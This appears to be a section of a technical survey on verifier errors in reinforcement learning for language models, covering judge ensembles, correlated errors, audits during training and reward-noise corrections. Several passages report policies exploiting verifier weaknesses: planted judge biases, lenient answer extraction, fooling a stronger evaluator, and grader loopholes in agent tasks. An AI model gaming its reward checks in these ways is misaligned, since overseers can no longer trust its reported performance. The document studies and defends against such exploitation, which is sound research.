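### Combining the votes of several judges

A developer can also combine the votes of several judges. Three common rules are *unanimity*, where an output needs every vote; *any-accept*, where one vote is enough; and *majority*. A test suite that requires every test to pass uses unanimity. The usual hybrid verifier is an any-accept ensemble with two members.

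Suppose each of three judges has an FPR and an FNR of 10%. If their errors are independent, a majority wrongly accepts an output when exactly two judges err or all three do:

$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 0.028$$

| Rule | FPR | FNR | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 10% | 10% | 0.80 |
| Unanimity | 0.1% | 27.1% | 0.73 |
| Any-accept | 27.1% | 0.1% | 0.73 |
| Majority | 2.8% | 2.8% | 0.94 |

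Unanimity suits developers who are mainly worried about false positives, and the any-accept rule suits those who are mainly worried about false negatives. Majority voting lowers both error rates. It also needs the third judge only when the first two disagree, which happens for 18% of outputs in this example.

If the three judges are identical, they always vote together, so all three rules leave both rates at 10%. Real panels lie between identical and independent judges. In a simple model, the judges all give the same verdict with probability ρ and otherwise judge independently, which makes ρ the correlation between their errors. Compared with independent judges, a ρ of 0.39 raises the FPR of a majority vote from 2.8% to 5.6%, and it raises the FPR of a unanimous vote more, from 0.1% to 4.0%.

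### Nine judges and two effective votes

The value of 0.39 comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, who tested nine language models from seven developers. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each item had labels from 100 people, and Kohli treated the most common label as correct. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. The formula that Xin used for rollouts in a group then gives the number of independent judges that the panel is worth:

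$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

At the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth less than 2.6.

The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Kohli estimated that a panel of independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have been right about 94% of the time. On two similar datasets, the panel was 6.5 and 2.5 points less accurate than its best judge. A developer would need trusted labels to identify the best judge, but those labels would be useful anyway.

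Choosing judges from different developers didn't solve the problem. The three most correlated pairs all combined models from different developers. Asking the judges to reason step by step made the correlation slightly higher. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) similarly found that ten open models provided as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. Differences in model family, prompt style and training seed didn't eliminate the shared errors.

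Some of the correlation arises because many test items were ambiguous, and a judge that chose a defensible minority reading was counted as wrong. By the same formula, ten human labels were equivalent to only four to six independent ones. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges.

Checking a maths answer against a reference is a different task, and judges may share fewer errors on it. But a wrong reference can mislead all of them in the same way.

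### Accounting for what judges have in common

Majority voting gives every judge equal weight, so Kohli tried other methods, including weighting judges by their measured accuracy. The consistently effective methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's performance and the performance predicted if the judges' errors were independent. A method that set the weights using correlations between judges closed 21% of the gap on one dataset but did worse than majority voting on another.

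*CARE* (2026) models the hidden influences that several judges share. For example, if two of three judges prefer long answers, both give a long answer a higher score even if it is no better than a short one, and a majority vote counts this as two pieces of evidence. CARE tries to separate such an influence from the quality of the answer. It can also show whether the influence is related to something visible, such as length or readability.

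The paper tests CARE on panels of 11 to 20 small models and reports better results than voting or averaging. Gupta and Joshi say it beats majority voting on most benchmarks. Kohli expects CARE to face the same limit as other methods but didn't test it. The two sets of results may not conflict, because CARE's judges were smaller and some of its tasks used numerical scores, which contain more information than a single label.

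If an influence such as answer length affects every judge in the same way and nothing else in the data reveals it, no method can separate it from quality. The judges' scores would look the same if longer answers really were better. The proofs by Moya and colleagues rely on a similar ambiguity.

### Using disagreement to choose what to review

Even when voting doesn't improve accuracy much, disagreement among verifiers can show which verdicts to check. A training system could send disputed outputs to a person or a stronger verifier, or leave them out of the update. Gupta and Joshi cite evidence that these outputs are mostly wrong, so rejecting them until they have been checked is a reasonable default.

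Kohli's results show how well this could work. The majority vote was wrong on about 280 of the 1,000 items:

| Votes | Items | Majority wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one judge disagrees | 681 | about 251 |
| All nine agree | 319 | 29 |

A perfect review of every disagreement would correct about 90% of the errors but would require checking 68% of the items. Reviewing only close votes would take less work but miss more errors.

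The other 29 errors would never trigger a review because all nine judges agreed on the wrong label. This happened on 9.1% of the unanimous items, compared with about 0.02% if the judges' errors had been independent. Identical judges would never disagree, so reviewing disagreements would find none of their errors. A random audit of unanimous verdicts is therefore still necessary, and its error rate shows how much that review misses.

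In a hybrid verifier, the rule and the model disagree whenever the model accepts an output that the rule rejected. The developer can log and audit these disagreements without extra computation. Some methods also use the model's verdicts on rejected outputs to estimate the rule's false negative rate during training. Neither use reveals wrong outputs that the rule accepts, because the model checks only the outputs that the rule rejects.

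### Have ensembles been tested in training?

The trials above tested hybrids of a rule and a model in reinforcement learning, but panels of judges apparently have not been tested this way. Gupta and Joshi, whose survey covers work published up to September 2026, list judge aggregation as untested in reinforcement learning. Kohli's panel judged fixed sets of items, not outputs produced during training.

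Training is a harder test because the policy changes its outputs in response to the reward. A majority vote should help, since an output that exploits only one judge's weakness earns no reward. But an output that exploits a weakness most judges share earns the full reward, so training can make such outputs more common, as with a single verifier.

Training a policy on its own majority vote gives an idea of the worst case for an ensemble, because every voter is the same model. The most common answer in a group of the policy's answers serves as the reference. Gupta and Joshi report that this can help on small problem sets but eventually fails in longer training on large ones. In one run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the average reward kept rising. A panel of different models should fail less easily, but measuring how much less would require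 a training run.

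## Estimating and correcting errors while training runs

Error rates measured before training can become outdated even if the verifier stays the same, because they are averages over the policy's outputs, which training changes. Suppose a problem asks for all solutions of x² = 9, and the checker tests only whether 3 and −3 both appear in the answer. It rejects "3" but accepts "−3, 0, 3". If 5% of the wrong answers to such problems contain every solution plus an extra value, the FPR is 5%. These answers earn a reward, so the policy may give them more often. If they grow to 30% of its wrong answers, the FPR rises to 30%.

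The FNR can fall or rise during training. It falls if the policy learns to write answers in a form the verifier recognises. Gupta and Joshi describe a policy that began boxing its answers so that math-verify would accept them. The FNR rises if the policy starts to solve problems whose correct answers the verifier often rejects.

### Evidence that the rates move

Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, trained small Qwen models on maths problems with a lenient verifier, which read the boxed answer if there was one and otherwise took the last number in the output. The policies gradually stopped boxing their answers. A strict verifier that rewarded only boxed answers removed this drift without lowering accuracy.

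The lenient rule allows a correct answer to appear outside a box, but such an answer goes through a cruder extraction step, which would extract 3 from "the answer is 12, by theorem 3". Error rates measured while the policy still boxed its answers would therefore be a poor guide to error rates on its later outputs.

Judges that work without a reference answer can get much worse as the policy improves. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models judge one another's solutions. The FPRs mentioned earlier are for Qwen2.5-72B as the judge, with 32% on solutions from Llama-3.1-8B and 83% on solutions from the stronger Qwen3-32B. J can't exceed 1 − FPR, so it was at most 0.17 on the stronger model's solutions. Weak models often made visible mistakes, such as contradicting themselves, while strong models tended to make one early mistake and then reason consistently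 from it, which is harder to notice.

Problem difficulty mainly affected the FNR. Gupta and Joshi report that in the same experiments, the judges rejected 49.0% of correct solutions to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% to the easiest. Zhou and colleagues found that judges tend to solve a problem themselves and compare answers, so they reject a correct solution when their own answer is wrong. Suppose a policy's correct solutions all come from the hardest and easiest quarters. If training raises the hardest quarter's share of them from 5% to 20%, the FNR rises from about 3% to about 10%.

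These experiments compared different models rather than one policy at different stages of training. The result for the FPR may not apply to checkers that have a reference, because a checker that reads only the final answer can't be misled by consistent reasoning. Gupta and Joshi call drift in such checkers a hypothesis, and the false positives in Zhang's leaky test suites did not grow over 800 steps. But Gupta and Joshi cite a measurement taken during training, in which a judge model graded medical answers against a list of criteria. The share of newly credited criteria that the answers didn't meet grew from 39% to 65% with a weak judge but showed no such trend with a strong one.

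### A running audit

A developer can follow these changes by repeating a small audit throughout training. The audit brings in knowledge that the training record lacks, which any guarantee against false positives requires. It could work like this:

1. The training software records each rollout's problem, type of answer and verdict, along with the version of the verifier.
2. Every 50 steps, the software draws 100 accepted and 100 rejected rollouts at random from the latest few steps, with at most one per problem.
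3. A stronger checker, such as a larger model with a calculator or a longer test suite, regrades both samples. A person reviews every disagreement and a random subset of the agreements.
4. The developer scales the results up to all recent rollouts and estimates the FPR, FNR and J, both overall and for each type of problem.
5. The developer compares the estimates with earlier audits and applies a rule written before training began.

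The interval between checks of the verifier should be shorter than the time a policy needs to learn an exploit. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment with eight biases planted in judge models. Policies began exploiting six of them after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two.

The stronger checker should not be part of the reward, or the policy will train against it too. Even then it can fail: in another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a policy trained with one judge produced outputs that also fooled the stronger judge used to evaluate the policy. A person should therefore review some cases where both checkers agree.

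Separate rates for each type of problem can reveal a fault that the overall rate hides. Here are imaginary estimates for the checker that tolerates extra values:

| Type of answer | Wrong rollouts accepted at step 100 | At step 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Single number | 20 of 2,000 (1%) | 18 of 1,800 (1%) |
| List of values | 50 of 1,000 (5%) | 210 of 700 (30%) |
| All | 70 of 3,000 (2.3%) | 228 of 2,500 (9.1%) |

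The overall FPR is still below 10%, but the checker now accepts almost a third of wrong lists. A sample of 100 accepted rollouts may include few lists, so the developer might sample more lists and give each one less weight in the overall estimate.

The rule could require the developer to repair the verifier, or remove a type of problem, if the FPR for that type exceeds 10% in two audits in a row. It could also require the developer to stop training, and later resume from an earlier checkpoint, if the average reward rises between audits while the estimated share of correct rollouts falls. Such a rule would probably have caught the collapse that Huang and colleagues saw with their fine-tuned reviewer.

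Waiting for a second audit to confirm an alarm prevents many false alarms. If each audit has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in ten audits is 40%, but the chance of two in a row among those ten is about 2%. Ten audits of 200 rollouts each would cover 0.4% of a run with 500 steps and 1,024 rollouts per step.

After a repair, the developer has to measure the rates again. Gupta and Joshi recommend that researchers report both rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training, and that they report an estimate of the true reward next to the training reward.

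### Correcting the reward for known error rates

If the audit gives reliable rates, a developer can use them to adjust the rewards without changing the verifier. Random errors turn a true reward *r*\* into an average verifier reward of FPR + J*r*\*. Cai and colleagues reverse this by subtracting the FPR from the verifier's reward *r* and dividing by J, which they call the *backward correction*:

$$\hat r = \frac{r - \mathrm{FPR}}{J}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\hat r \mid r^*] = r^*$$

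With an FPR of 5% and an FNR of 20%, J is 0.75. An accepted output scores 0.95/0.75 = 1.267, and a rejected one scores −0.05/0.75 = −0.067. The verifier accepts 80% of correct outputs and 5% of wrong ones, so the expected scores are

$$\text{correct: } 0.80(1.267) + 0.20(-0.067) = 1, \qquad \text{wrong: } 0.05(1.267) + 0.95(-0.067) = 0$$

The correction removes the average error, but each verdict is as likely to be wrong as before. If the verifier accepts an output with probability *p*, the variance of its corrected score is *p*(1 − *p*)/J². The table covers the case where the FPR and FNR are equal.

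| FPR and FNR | J | Accepted | Rejected | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.125 | −0.125 | 0.14 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 1.75 | −0.75 | 1.31 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 3 | −2 | 6 |
| 45% | 0.1 | 5.5 | −4.5 | 24.75 |

At a J of 0.1, a correct output has a 45% chance of scoring −4.5. The average score is still right, but training needs many more rollouts for the errors to cancel out. Mistakes in the estimated rates also matter more when J is small. If the true J is 0.1 and the developer estimates 0.05, every score doubles in size.

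### Why normalization can cancel the correction

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If the developer corrects the rewards first, these two steps undo the correction. For example, in a group with five accepted and three rejected rollouts, the original rewards of 1 and 0 give advantages of +0.77 and −1.29. The corrected rewards of 1.267 and −0.067 have an average of 0.767 and a standard deviation of 0.645, so the advantages are again +0.77 and −1.29.

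The correction therefore has to replace the division by the group's standard deviation or come after it. Cai and colleagues correct the rewards, subtract the average of the other rollouts in the group, and divide by a fixed or slowly changing number.

*Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) proposes two methods. One corrects the rewards and subtracts the group average but doesn't divide by a standard deviation. The other divides by an estimate of the standard deviation that the true rewards would have. To get this estimate, it calculates the variance of the corrected rewards and subtracts the part that verifier errors add.

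The estimate can fail in a small group. With the same error rates and seven of eight rollouts accepted, the estimated variance is −0.08. A variance cannot be negative, so the method substitutes a small positive number.

Subtracting the group average also removes most of what the backward correction does:

$$\hat r_i - \mathrm{mean}(\hat r) = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{J}$$

The FPR cancels, leaving only the factor 1/J. If the developer uses one J for the whole run, the correction multiplies the reward part of every update by the same number. This scaling matters when training penalises drift from a reference model, because random errors weaken the reward but not the penalty. Dividing the reward part by J restores the balance. Multiplying the penalty by J would also restore it, but the update steps would differ in size.

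### A correction that needs only the FNR

Cai and colleagues also propose a *forward correction*, which multiplies each rollout's part of the update by FNR if the verifier accepted it and by FNR − 1 if the verifier rejected it. With an FNR of 20%, the weights are +0.2 and −0.8. Their expected values are

$$\text{correct: } 0.80(0.2) + 0.20(-0.8) = 0, \qquad \text{wrong: } 0.05(0.2) + 0.95(-0.8) = -0.75$$

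On average, the update directly lowers the probability of wrong outputs, with strength J, and doesn't directly change the probability of correct ones. Because probabilities sum to one, lowering some raises others, so the expected update has the same direction as one based on the true reward. The method doesn't need the false positive rate, which affects only the strength of the update.

The weights never exceed 1 in size, so the forward correction avoids the extreme scores in the table. However, it doesn't recover any lost information. The gap between the average weights of correct and wrong outputs shrinks as J falls, and the random variation relative to that gap is the same as for the backward correction.

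The forward correction weights each rollout by its original reward minus a constant, 1 − FNR. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that, in the simplest theory, subtracting any constant leaves the expected update unchanged, but they argue that the choice of constant still matters in practice because of clipping, the drift penalty and small batches. When all the rewards in a group agree, standard GRPO learns nothing from them. With the forward correction and an FNR of 0.2, eight rejected rollouts each get −0.8 and eight accepted ones each get +0.2. The developer therefore has to avoid subtracting the group average afterwards, because that would cancel the constant.

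### Estimating the FNR through appeals

To estimate the FNR during training, Cai and colleagues send a random 10% of the rule's rejections to TinyV, the small judge model that Xu and colleagues trained. They call this step an appeal. Suppose the rule accepts 400 of 1,024 rollouts and rejects 624. The software appeals about 62 rejections, and TinyV overturns ten. Each stands for ten rejections, so the estimate is 100 false negatives:

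$$\widehat{\mathrm{FNR}} = \frac{100}{100 + 400} = 20\%$$

This assumes that the rule accepts almost no wrong outputs. Ten overturned verdicts is a small number, so the software keeps a running average that gives 90% of the weight to the previous estimate and 10% to the new one. After a sudden change in the true FNR, this average takes about 22 updates to move 90% of the way to the new value.

TinyV's false positives can badly distort the estimated FNR when most rollouts are wrong. Suppose only 50 of 1,024 rollouts are correct and the rule rejects ten of them, so the true FNR is 20%. If TinyV accepts all ten but also accepts 5% of the 974 wrong rollouts, the estimated FNR is about 59%.

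Something similar may have happened in one of the paper's own runs. The software sent 9.3% of all rollouts to TinyV for a second check, and TinyV overturned 27% of those rejections. If the software sent one rejection in ten throughout the run, the rule rejected about 93% of rollouts, and the formula gives an average FNR of roughly 78%.

That is far above what the paper found when it compared the rule with known answers on MATH-500. Gupta and Joshi give the rule's FNR there as 10.4%, but Cai and colleagues got this figure by dividing 52 wrongly rejected answers by all 500 outputs, not just the correct ones. If about half of the outputs were correct, the FNR was about 20%. The model verifier's false positive figure of 33.6% is also a share of all outputs, so its FPR was at least 40%.

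### Results with artificial errors

Cai and colleagues trained small models on maths problems and added random errors to the rewards, with an FPR of 10% and an FNR of 20%. Both corrections brought scores close to those from training with correct rewards. They also prevented performance from falling outside maths. Llama-3.2-3B's score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, fell from 73.9% to 43.9% after training on the uncorrected rewards, but was about 74% with either correction.

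A second test used errors that depended on the format of the answer. The FPR was 20%, and the FNR was 5% for some formats and 45% for others. The verifier always gave the same output the same verdict. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 20.3% on six benchmarks before training. After training, it averaged 17.6% without correction, 31.2% with the backward correction and 31.9% with the forward correction.

Knowing the error rates can't explain most of the backward correction's 13.6-point lead, because fixed rates affect only the overall scale of the update. The corrected version also left out the division by the group's standard deviation, which may account for much of the gain. That division gives a lone false positive in a group of wrong answers a very large advantage.

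El Mansouri and colleagues make a cleaner comparison, because in their main experiments neither the corrected nor the uncorrected version divides by the standard deviation. The table shows some of their results on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

| Model | FPR / FNR | Correct rewards | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 10% / 20% | 74.3% | 69.4% | 71.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 40% / 50% | 74.3% | 48.4% | 56.3% |
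| Llama-3.2-1B | 10% / 20% | 65.7% | 59.8% | 71.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 40% / 50% | 65.7% | 35.0% | 38.5% |

The correction helped in all ten settings that El Mansouri and colleagues tried with these two models. But in the third row, training with errors and a correction beat training with no errors by more than 5 points. They suggest that the correction acts as regularization. Another possibility is that the original settings made the reward too weak for this model, and that multiplying it by 1/J, or 1.43, would have helped even with correct rewards.

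Singh and colleagues found that doubling the learning rate raised the accuracy of standard GRPO by 1.9 points on Qwen3-0.6B but lowered it on another model. An uncorrected run with a retuned learning rate and drift penalty would therefore be a fairer baseline for these corrections.

### Results with real verifiers

To study real errors, Cai and colleagues used a rule-based checker and compared four ways of computing the reward. The table gives average scores on the six benchmarks.

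| Model | Rule | Model judge | Rule with appeals | Appeals and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 31.6% | 27.0% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 50.8% | 49.6% | 51.2% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 15.9% | 8.7% | 14.1% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 41.1% | 29.6% | 39.3% | 43.1% |

The forward correction raised scores by 1.4 to 2.4 points over the rule alone. Appeals without the correction lowered scores for three of the four models, whereas Xu and colleagues raised scores by having TinyV review every rejection. When only a tenth of rejections are appealed, few of the rule's mistakes get fixed, and the same answer can receive a reward in one rollout and none in the next.

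The gains from the forward correction are consistent across models, but their cause is uncertain. If the FNR estimates were as inflated as the appeal statistics suggest, the method helped without measuring the FNR accurately. Some of the gains may come from learning from groups in which the verifier rejected every rollout.

El Mansouri and colleagues instead corrected the verdicts of reward models, whose scores they converted to accept or reject. They estimated the error rates once, before training, on 20% of the problems. Half of the answers in this sample were correct, and the team made the other half by altering correct answers, for example by changing numbers. With 747 answers of each kind, their theory guarantees with 95% confidence that the estimate of J is within 0.11 of the true value. A standard approximation gives a narrower margin of about 0.05 for one of the reward models.

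Neither margin accounts for the difference between altered answers and a policy's own mistakes. HERO uses one of the reward models, AceMath-7B-RM, which accepted a far larger share of wrong answers in Tao and colleagues' test than in this sample.

On GSM8K, the correction raised Qwen3-0.6B's score by 2.3 points with either reward model, and Llama-3.2-1B's by 4.5 points with one and 6.7 with the other. On programming problems, where the reward model's J was only 0.24, the gains were 1.5 and 0.1 points.

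The version that divides by an estimated standard deviation also did better, raising Qwen3-0.6B from 76.5% to 79.1% with one of the reward models. A third version, which corrected the rewards but divided by their ordinary standard deviation, scored 72.8%. El Mansouri and colleagues take the drop as evidence that both parts of their method are necessary, but by their own algebra this third version makes the same updates as no correction. The 3.7-point difference between these two equivalent methods is therefore probably due to chance, and it is larger than the 2.6-point gain.

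### Errors tied to particular problems

A single pair of error rates, averaged over all problems, can be wrong for every individual problem. Suppose 10% of the reference answers are wrong. On those problems, the verifier rejects every correct answer and accepts 30% of wrong ones, so J is −0.3. It makes no errors on the other 90%. If the share of correct outputs is the same on every problem, the overall FPR is 3%, the FNR is 10% and J is 0.87.

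The backward correction divides the learning signal by 0.87 on every problem. On problems with wrong references, this changes the signal from −0.3 to −0.34, so the policy learns the wrong answers slightly faster. The forward correction doesn't reverse the direction either. Gupta and Joshi report that it failed in Zhu and Kang's experiments with wrong references, even with the true error rates.

Using a separate J for each problem would reverse the update direction on problems where J is negative. But estimating each J requires trusted labels for outputs to that problem, and anyone who can label them can usually correct the reference answer instead. El Mansouri and colleagues leave per-problem rates to future work.

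Exploitable false positives cause a similar problem. With an FPR of 5% and an FNR of 20%, a wrong output that the verifier always accepts receives a corrected reward of 1.267 every time, while correct outputs average 1, so the exploit is still rewarded more. Gupta and Joshi note that nobody has tested either correction against such errors. Cai and colleagues recommend also improving the verifier if its errors depend on features that the policy can change.

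### The cost of correcting and repairing

Correcting the update itself adds almost no computation, and estimating the rates takes little extra work. Cai and colleagues made about 8,300 calls to TinyV in the run whose appeal statistics are given above, or one for every 11 rollouts. El Mansouri and colleagues needed trusted answers for about 1,500 problems.

The policy also learns more slowly from noisy rewards, which is harder to notice. If half the outputs are correct, the corrected rewards in the main example have 1.7 times the variance of true rewards, so the training algorithm needs roughly 1.7 times as many rollouts for an equally precise average. If both error rates are 30%, it needs about six times as many. Generating rollouts is one of the largest expenses in training, so a repair that raises J can save as much money as it costs.

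Repairing false negatives may take little more time than correcting for them. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, having TinyV review every rejection added 6% to the time per step. Sending it only a tenth of rejections could save most of that extra time, but would leave most of the mistaken verdicts in place. Singh and colleagues solved their boxing problem by changing one rule in the verifier.

Other repairs take much more work (the engineers spent 404 hours on SWE-bench Pro), but they can fix errors that correcting for the average error rate cannot. Gupta and Joshi found that rechecking the labels was the only remedy that worked for wrong references. They also cite a project that cut successful exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% by closing loopholes in the graders for software agents, without making the agents worse at their tasks.

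The running audit can help a developer choose between fixing problems and applying a correction. If most errors come from a few types of problem, repairing or removing those problems is usually better. A correction is more suitable for errors that are spread thinly across many problems, don't depend on what the policy writes, and would take too long to fix one by one.
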